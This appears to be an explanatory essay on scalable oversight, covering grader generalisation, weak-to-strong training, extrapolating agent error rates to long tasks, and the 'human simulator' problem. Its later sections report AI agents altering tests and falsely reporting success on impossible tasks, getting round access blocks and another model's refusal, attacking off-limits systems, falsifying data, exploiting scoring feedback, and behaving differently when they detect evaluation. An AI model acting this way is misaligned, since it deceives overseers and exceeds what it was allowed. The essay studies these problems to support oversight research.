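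A 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from all five difficulty levels, when a grader was used to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem. A majority vote among 256 solutions reached 46.0%. The grader's advantage over majority voting was larger on Levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. Sun and colleagues therefore concluded that graders generalise to hard problems better than solvers do.

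Graders can still miss many correct solutions. In a similar experiment with programming, a grader trained on introductory problems chose one of 16 programs for each of 300 interview-level problems. It chose a correct program for 10.7% of the problems, compared with 3.3% when it had only one program to choose from. But at least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of the problems, so the grader found a correct program for only about three-fifths of the problems that had one.

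Sun and colleagues also used the graders' scores as rewards to train a solver with 7 billion parameters. This raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly more than the 33.0% of an earlier model that had trained on all five levels. But most of the gain was on easy problems:

| | Before | After | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 (238 problems) | 44.1% | 53.8% | 23 |
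| Levels 4 and 5 (262 problems) | 14.9% | 16.0% | 3 |

Another training method reached the same accuracies without using any hard problems, so the grader's scores on hard problems may have contributed very little to the 34.0%. The experiments in which graders chose between solutions are better evidence that grading carries over to hard problems.

All these solvers are also weak by current standards. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 69% of the MATH test problems.

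### What a grader learns to reward

A grader can get hard cases right for the wrong reason. Clymer and colleagues trained reward models to choose the better of two responses to one kind of instruction, then tested them on another kind. They did this for 69 pairs of instruction types, six of which went from easy to hard in areas such as mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. After training on easy puzzles, a 30-billion-parameter model scored about 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%.

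The graders also generalised well between very different subjects. For example, a grader trained on programming questions judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. One possible explanation is that the graders had learned to recognise whether a response follows the instruction.

More carefully designed tests showed that graders trained on ordinary instructions often had not learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. Suppose an instruction asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that anyone who used capitals would receive $100. On examples like this, the graders often chose the disobedient response. Across all the tests, the 30-billion-parameter grader chose the obedient response 66% of the time. Its choices matched those of a much cruder rule 70% of the time. That rule picks whichever response the original language model assigned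 a higher probability.

Good responses are usually also probable, so ordinary tests don't distinguish the two. Larger models did better when the subject or difficulty changed in ordinary ways, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose wrong reasons.

In most of the cases that Clymer and colleagues tried, taking 6 of the 650 training examples from the new kind of instruction was enough to fix the problem. But a grader that had learned to prefer short responses still preferred them even when a tenth of its training examples favoured long ones. Adding examples also requires someone to notice the problem and know the right answers.

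Training a solver against a flawed grader is riskier than using the grader to compare ordinary responses. Clymer and colleagues point out that the solver may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, so the grader has to do well in the worst case and not just on average.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong experiments, the larger model would learn its supervisor's mistakes if it simply copied the labels.

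In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, using a method that encouraged GPT-4 to disagree with the labels when it was confident. The resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and it solved even some hard problems that the weaker model got wrong. The method did not work for predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, which is the task that reward models perform. Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than the weaker model's errors were for GPT-4.

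Researchers score such experiments by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

The gap recovered is (S − W)/(C − W), where W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and C is its accuracy after training on correct labels. This measure can overstate the benefit of weak training if the strong model is already good without it. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% with no training, 78% after training on the supervisor's labels, and 80% after training on correct labels. The gap recovered is 18/20, or 90%. If we replace W with the untrained strong model's accuracy, as Hase and colleagues do for this reason, it is 3/5, or 60%.

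In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot responses is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. Anthropic estimates that the agents' work cost about $18,000.

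One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, treats the supervisor's label as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose the strong model initially gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor, which is right 65% of the time on such questions, labels B as better. The weights are then 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 for A and 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 for B, so the probability that A is better is 0.28/0.41, or about 68%. The method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of question, trains the student on the resulting probabilities, and repeats this with the student's improved judgements. *Trust Functions* (2026) also has the student learn when to trust its weak teacher.

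Wen and colleagues then used two of the agents' methods to train graders to judge whether solutions in mathematics and programming were correct. The tests included problems from recent American Invitational Mathematics Examinations and programming tasks harder than those in training. The agents' best method worked in both subjects. The other, which relied on the strong model's initial judgments, worked in mathematics but failed in programming, where those judgments were much less accurate. When the researchers applied the method in the example above to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance.

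The 97% also depended on feedback that people overseeing hard tasks would not have. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against those labels. They sometimes used these scores to look for shortcuts. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In programming, they worked out which programs came from the same model and which of these groups contained more correct programs. Both shortcuts can raise the score without making the grader better at judging a solution.

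### Why the studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies overestimated generalisation partly because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. If models find many of the questions that are hard for people easy, the "hard" test questions may be only slightly harder for the model than the "easy" training questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found that their model's accuracy also fell on questions that people find harder, and their results were similar when they measured difficulty by the errors of smaller models.

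Group size probably matters too. For that last measure, Hase and colleagues compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%. Kordi and colleagues divided the questions into tenths, so they could look at the very easiest and very hardest questions separately.

The two studies also use different baselines. Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no training. If neither kind of training helps, easy training can match hard training without being useful. This may have happened with grade-school science, where Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any group.

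Some of the reported losses may come from the training method. Chen and colleagues found that training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate answers to MATH problems of all levels lowered its accuracy from 68.8% to 23.6%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to 74.0%. Kordi and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained on the solutions that come with MATH, so they used model-written solutions instead. A harmful training method could explain why accuracy sometimes fell below its starting level, but not why the results got worse as the gap in difficulty grew.

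A short experiment can also make training look harmful when longer training would help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that models trained on long worked solutions can get worse at other kinds of task at first, then become better at them than they were before training.

Perhaps the most important question is whether training teaches a new skill or draws out one the model already has. Ten third-grade science questions can't teach anyone college physics, so the 57% that Hase and colleagues measured must come from knowledge the model already had. They also got good results when they left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal activity. The reinforcement-learning results of Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their larger model reached 73.6% after training on a tenth of the MATH training problems, and only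 74.0% after training on the test problems themselves. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a mathematical theory on this idea, but it assumes that the strong model acquired the relevant knowledge before weak supervision began.

If training mainly draws out existing skills, easy examples should help with hard problems that the model can almost solve, but do little for problems far beyond its ability. This would explain why stronger models often benefit more. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that training on worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game improved stronger models in several other subjects, while weaker models mostly learned to write longer answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that failed to generalise from a few examples or from unreliable rewards until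 it was trained further on text from the subject and on worked reasoning.

Drawing out a model's existing knowledge can go wrong when a hard problem requires the model to depart from that knowledge. Chen and colleagues rewrote some mathematics problems so that each stated an unfamiliar rule. In one, a car travels 120 km in 2 hours, and the problem defines speed as time divided by distance. The correct answer is 1/60, but the model answered 60. After reinforcement learning, the larger model solved 74.8% of ordinary problems but only 41.2% of the rewritten ones.

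The models' original training text may also have included the test questions. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule this out, because the questions are public and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what that text contained. If a model has memorised the answers to hard questions, a few easy examples may be enough to prompt it to give them, which would make easy training look as good as hard training. In Kordi and colleagues' study, memorisation could raise accuracy before training and hide any gain. Testing on questions written after a model's original training ended would avoid the problem.

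### Hard problems with known answers

Like other experiments on oversight, all these studies needed hard problems with known answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to problems such as open scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. A college question is hard for a third-grader, but some people can answer it, and a model may have read many of their explanations.

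Clymer and colleagues point out that a model used as a grader could score well on all their tests by imitating human judgement, a skill that might not carry over to work that people misjudge. They suggest testing tasks at which models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. The right answer can be checked against the text.

In mathematics, a researcher could also train a grader on informal proofs that people can check, then test it on much harder ones that a program such as Lean later accepts or rejects. This would extend the tests beyond what any person could grade unaided, but it would not help with fuzzy tasks.

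## How well do error rates on short tasks predict error rates on long ones?

An error rate measured on short tasks predicts the error rate on long ones only if we also know how errors at different steps are related. If they are independent, the error rate on long tasks is simple to calculate, and even a very low error rate on short tasks may not be enough to justify trust in long ones.

Suppose an AI agent gets 3,000 separate one-step tasks right. Since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, the agent would complete a 1,000-step task, in which every step must be right, with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. But the perfect record is also compatible with a much lower error rate, such as 0.01%, at which the agent would succeed 90% of the time.

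To be equally confident that the agent completes the long task 99% of the time, the tester would need about 298,000 one-step tests without a failure. About 298 flawless runs of the whole task would give the same confidence with the same number of steps, and the tester wouldn't have to assume that errors at different steps are independent. People test single steps because they can't check the long task, even though this doesn't reduce the number of steps to check.

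### Corrected, shared and compounding errors

The table shows how much the 37% depends on what happens to the errors. In every row but the fifth, the average error rate for a single attempt at a step is 0.1%.

| Errors over 1,000 steps | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent and never corrected | 37% |
| A check catches 90% of them, and the agent redoes those steps | 90% |
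| The agent tries each step three times, independently, and takes a majority vote | 99.7% |
| The same vote, but one error in ten affects all three attempts | 90% |
| The error rate rises steadily from 0.1% at the start to 0.3% at the end | 13.5% |
| One task in a thousand goes wrong at every step, and the others never do | 99.9% |

Majority voting is very effective against independent errors, because two of the three attempts have to fail together for the vote to be wrong. It can't correct errors that all three attempts share, which cause nearly all the failures in the fourth row.

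In the last row, steps of the same task tend to fail together, which makes the average long task more likely to succeed. Other patterns of error can make success less likely. If the agent always fails at the 500th step and nowhere else, its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it never completes the task. A tester who doesn't know how the errors are related can only conclude that the success rate is between 0 and 99.9%.

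One-step tests are also likely to miss errors that build on one another, because each test starts fresh. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues had language models keep a running total over many turns. The models made more mistakes when earlier turns contained wrong answers. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

Shared errors matter for research as well as for computation. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that a new model is not scheming. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

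### Time horizons and the constant failure rate

METR measures the length of tasks an agent can handle with a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert takes. To estimate it, METR runs the agent on many tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. The horizon is not the time the agent itself spends working, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

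The task also has to be a single connected piece of work. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for why success falls with length: the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however much of the task it has already done. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

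chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so its 50% time horizon is one day, not two. A constant rate would make sense if long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and agents rarely recover from mistakes.

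Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six agents and found that it matched the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. The curve also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were.

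In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But half the time is not good enough for most work. Under a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is

27 hours × log 0.99 / log 0.5 = 27 hours × 0.0145 ≈ 0.39 hours,

or about 23 minutes. At 99.9% it is just over two minutes.

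METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Broken tasks would also matter more, because if one task in a hundred is impossible because of a setup fault, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

An AI's time horizon usually shrinks more than Ord's model implies when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

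Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis that used a more flexible curve, 2^(−(t/h)^k). With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The best-fitting k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better.

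These curves are close together near the 50% horizon, where most of the data lie, but they differ greatly elsewhere. Here are three of them for an agent with a 27-hour horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Falling rate, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic, with the 80% horizon set at a quarter of the 50% one | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 9% |

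Compared with a constant failure rate, one that falls over the course of a task implies better results on very long tasks but worse prospects for anyone who needs high reliability. Ord concluded that 99% horizons, the task lengths at which the success rate is 99%, are very uncertain.

A mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce the better fit, so the fit doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. The overall success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, a loss of 28% in the first hour. Between ten and eleven hours, the success rate falls by only 7% of its ten-hour value, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks and the extra hour affects almost only the easy ones. The average failure rate therefore falls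 as tasks get longer, even though the rate within each group stays constant.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when METR's curves decline this gradually, they can never rule out this explanation, however much data goes into them. But running each task more than once can help. If the failure rate is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. This remains true in the mixture above, where both probabilities are 56%. If the failure rate falls during a task, two successful runs of a one-hour task should be as likely as one successful run of a task longer than two hours.

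Zhao found the opposite, a rising error rate, in METR's data. A typical leading model was about as likely to succeed on both of two equally long tasks as on a single task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long as either. In the older of METR's two public data sets, this was evidence against a constant or falling rate for all five leading models. In the newer one, the result depended on which tasks Zhao used. When the analysis included only tasks with measured human times, the evidence disappeared for all ten leading models.

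Even where the result holds, an eight-hour task may be harder per hour for an agent than a two-hour one right from the start, rather than having a failure rate that rises along the way. METR never tests the first two hours of an eight-hour task as a separate task, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily with human time. A tester who extrapolated from the 2-to-30-minute range would greatly overestimate how well agents do on five-hour tasks.

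### Random or systematic failures

A failure rate also doesn't show whether the agent would fail again on the same task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks the agent can do, and repeating a task it can't do doesn't help.

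In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how models' errors change as tasks get longer. They ran models repeatedly on the same questions and split the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. In all the tasks and models they measured, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models weren't consistently less random.

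This fits METR's results, because random errors can make up a growing share of failures while most failures are still systematic. It would also be fairly encouraging for oversight, since random errors can be detected by running a task several times and comparing the results. But Hägele and colleagues measured length by how much reasoning the model did or how many actions it took, which may not correspond to how long the task would take a person.

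### Benchmarks and real work

All these curves describe METR's tasks, which are self-contained and mostly scored automatically. The horizons are uncertain even for these tasks. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the doubling time. The 23-minute horizon could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 54 minutes.

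The difference from ordinary work seems to be much larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents, working on their own, completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. A 27-hour horizon would give 93% on a three-hour task if the failure rate were constant, and still 83% if k = 0.6. The agents at OpenAI may not have used the model with that horizon.

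In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. At a constant failure rate, agents with that horizon would complete about 4% of three-hour tasks, but they completed nearly half. A constant rate would therefore have greatly overestimated their success if applied to METR's horizon, and greatly underestimated it if applied to OpenAI's own short tasks.

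### Testing an extrapolation before relying on it

The most direct way to test whether error rates on short tasks predict those on longer ones is to make a prediction for somewhat longer tasks and then check it. Suppose an agent completes 95% of one-hour tasks and 90% of two-hour tasks. If its failure rate per hour is constant, it should complete about 81% of four-hour tasks and 66% of eight-hour tasks. If it then completes only 70 of 100 four-hour tasks, the prediction is off by nearly three standard errors, and the eight-hour figure shouldn't be trusted either. Researchers can run the same test with increasing difficulty instead of length. A correct prediction at four hours doesn't establish that the eight-hour prediction is correct, and the test works only while somebody can grade the longer or harder tasks.

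Writing the prediction down in advance helps. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra had decided this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks. Cotra's forecast was about future models, so even an accurate one wouldn't show how a given model's success rate declines as tasks get longer.

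In 2021, Cotra proposed an approach called sandwiching for tasks that are hard to judge. Researchers choose a task where the model knows more than the people overseeing it but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the answers. For example, people without medical training might use a model to diagnose a difficult case that doctors have already diagnosed.

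*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) tested sandwiching on difficult exam questions and on questions about long texts that people had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or people alone. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests for research judgement. However, sandwiching can't reveal errors that the experts share, or show whether a method that helps a novice match a doctor would also help a doctor match a system that knows more than any doctor.

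Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research questions that people answered only after the model's training cutoff. Researchers could give a model the notes and code from the first half of a finished project, have it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with what the project found. More such questions are available for older models, because their cutoffs are earlier.

The model can't have memorised these answers, and the overseers needn't know them during the test. But people managed to settle all of these questions, usually within a few years, and published findings are probably clearer than most research. A model could do well on these questions and still be wrong about ones that stay open for decades. All three tests also assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody can check it.

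### Google's quantum circuits

Google faced a similar problem in 2019 with a quantum processor called Sycamore. Its researchers ran random circuits on 53 quantum bits and claimed that no ordinary computer could do the same in a reasonable time. But to score the output, they needed an ordinary computer to calculate how likely each result should have been, so if the claim was right, nobody could check the largest circuits.

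Each run outputs a string of 53 zeros and ones. The score is 2⁵³ times the average probability of the observed strings on a perfect processor, minus 1. It is about 1 for a perfect processor and 0 for one that outputs strings at random. Under Google's assumptions, the score estimates the fidelity, which is roughly the chance that a run contains no errors.

The researchers first predicted the fidelity from the error rates of the parts, just like the 1,000-step calculation above. The largest circuit had 1,113 operations on single quantum bits, with an average error of 0.16%, and 430 on pairs, with an average error of 0.62%. Reading out each of the 53 bits had an average error of 3.8%. Multiplying the chances of success gives

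0.9984¹¹¹³ × 0.9938⁴³⁰ × 0.962⁵³ ≈ 0.15%.

Google's own prediction, which used separate error rates for the individual parts, was 0.2%.

They then checked this by running shorter circuits that an ordinary computer could still simulate, and simplified versions of the long ones. In some simplified versions, they removed all the operations that linked two halves of the processor, so that a computer could simulate each half separately. In others, they removed only some of these operations. Wherever they could also simulate the full circuit, it scored about the same as both kinds of simplified circuit. The largest circuits they could score were simplified ones, which scored 0.224%, and they inferred that the full circuits did about as well.

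Critics disputed both halves of the claim. Google had estimated that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match the largest experiment. Within days, IBM researchers replied that it should need only 2.5 days, and in 2021 Pan, Chen and Zhang did a comparable calculation in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. Google's estimate was too high because it extrapolated the running time of the methods Google knew, and others found faster ones.

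In *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), Kalai, Rinott and Shoham doubted the prediction of fidelity. Multiplying the error rates assumes that errors are independent. They found this surprising for a real device, yet the predictions were very accurate. They also found that the output didn't fit Google's noise model, and they questioned how Google had calibrated the processor.

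Faster simulation eventually allowed researchers to check the full circuits. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used a Chinese supercomputer to calculate the ideal probabilities of three million strings that Google had recorded from the largest circuit. The resulting score was 0.191%, which agrees with Google's 0.224%, since chance alone moves the score by about 0.06 percentage points with that many strings. Google's extrapolation of the processor's error rate therefore held up, at least for this circuit, although the estimate that simulation would take 10,000 years proved too high.

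## Can a system behave well on every case we can check and badly elsewhere?

Yes, because a system can follow the rule "give the answer the checker would accept" instead of "give the true answer". The two rules lead to the same behaviour wherever the checker is right, so the system can look perfect until it meets a case the checker would get wrong. How often training produces such a system is much less settled.

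Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem by imagining a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. To forecast well, it has to work out what will happen in the vault, including things the camera misses. The owners therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

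People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports where the predictor places the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
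|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond after taping a photograph of it over the lens | A photograph with visible tape | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond after replacing the camera's signal with a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly. They would wrongly label the fourth "yes", so adding that case to the training data would favour the human simulator.

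### The argument step by step

The general argument doesn't depend on vaults:

1. Training and testing rely on a checker's verdicts.
2. There is a set of cases, C, on which the checker is always right.
3. On C, a system that gives true answers and a system that gives acceptable answers therefore produce the same outputs.
4. Training and testing that look only at outputs on C give both systems the same score.
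5. Outside C, the checker is sometimes wrong, and there the two systems differ.

A perfect score on C therefore doesn't show which of the two systems people have.

The logic is sound, but it would apply equally to a silly rule such as "tell the truth until 2031". The human simulator deserves more attention because its rule produced the labels, so even a few systematic mistakes in them make it fit better than the direct translator. If the checker is wrong about 50 of 10,000 training cases in a predictable way, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,950.

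More successes on C don't change the odds between the two reporters. In the earlier formula for conjectures, t was the chance that a false claim would survive the checks. Here t is exactly 1, because a human simulator is certain to pass every check in C. The successes do rule out many other bad reporters, such as one that guesses.

### Mistakes that survive review

A system can learn to do what its checker approves of without having any hidden plan. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people train an AI research agent on their approval, the training discourages only the mistakes they notice.

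Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a month, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers notice 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in all. Training then removes 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 8 obvious and 18 subtle. The next month, reviewers notice only about 9 of these 26. The work has improved, but reviewers who think they still notice 74% of mistakes will estimate that it contains about 12, less than half the true number.

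Farmers who weed rice fields by hand have had a similar effect on barnyard grass. They pull up the plants they recognise, and over many generations some populations of the weed have come to look like rice.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that lets the model under test recognize the test. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. But if people mistakenly judge a powerful AI system to be safe, the system might do damage before anyone could correct the mistake.

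### Tasks with no honest solution

Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes one test that requires a function to return 4 and another that requires 5 for the same input. An agent can report the contradiction or cheat, for instance by altering the tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues take both figures from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models.

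An agent can pass the tests for an ordinary task by doing the work. If the task is impossible, the agent can pass only by cheating, so training that rewards passing can only reward cheating.

This can make an agent look far more reliable on hard tasks than it is. Suppose it honestly completes 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and cheats undetected on 45% of the tasks it can't complete. About 2% of its apparent successes on easy tasks are false, compared with 64% on hard tasks, even though it cheats at the same rate when stuck.

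Instructions can reduce cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems by default and on 20% when told not to. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per rate. If so, the models' default rates differ by only three attempts.

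Some newer models do much better on related tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's models got worse before they improved. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. In about 1 in 400 real coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-6 Astra, released in September:

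| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking an off-limits system during a nearly impossible hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a second model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round an access error or similar warning | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The tests in the second and third rows are very similar. Both begin just after something has blocked the agent, and OpenAI built both after it had finished training Astra. Astra never tried to get round the block in the second test, but it tried in about a fifth of runs in the third. Someone who had run only the first two tests in the table would have seen a perfect record.

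OpenAI warns that the zero in the first row is limited evidence about other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different simulated hacking exercise, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

### Systems that recognise a check

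A system might also behave well only when it detects that it is being checked. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour, but an AI model could learn something similar if the checked cases are recognisably different from the rest. A scheming model, as defined earlier, would also have a reason to behave well during tests, because passing would help it pursue its hidden objective later.

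Testing doesn't change how numbers or protocols behave. Pólya's conjecture fails at 906,150,257 even if nobody checks that far, and a process in a token ring follows the same template whether or not a model checker is exploring it. Google's quantum processor had the same error rates on circuits that nobody could yet simulate as on circuits that could be simulated.

Extending the checks can reveal a fault in a program, but not in a system that recognises the checks and behaves well during them. A program with room for 1,000 items fails when a tester tries 1,001. Such a system will behave well at 1,001 and at any other size, as long as it still recognises the check.

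Current models often detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7%. In one of these tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often detected that it was being evaluated and because the testing period was short.

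But noticing a test doesn't always change how a model behaves. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, and Astra still seriously misbehaved about 57% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Thinking it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute doesn't know whether Astra attacked outside targets partly because it thought they were simulations.

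### Does training favour the honest rule?

When several rules score equally well, training favours some over others, possibly the simpler ones. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which could well be simpler than the human simulator's whole model of how people reason about the vault. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters during training.

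Christiano and colleagues reply that the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. The entry for "diamond" is short if the predictor keeps track of solid objects, but it is a long calculation if the predictor keeps track of atoms. The dictionary could keep growing as predictors become more sophisticated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two.

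A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer a single question, whereas the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues think the penalty might work with well-chosen training cases, but it fails if a person's reasoning about those cases is easy to reproduce.

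They also consider rewarding reporters that can answer before the predictor has worked out the final video. But it can be clear what people will believe before it is clear what will happen. For example, a thief may fake the camera's signal first and decide later whether to take the diamond. Once the signal is fake, a reporter can be sure that the owners will think the diamond is safe.

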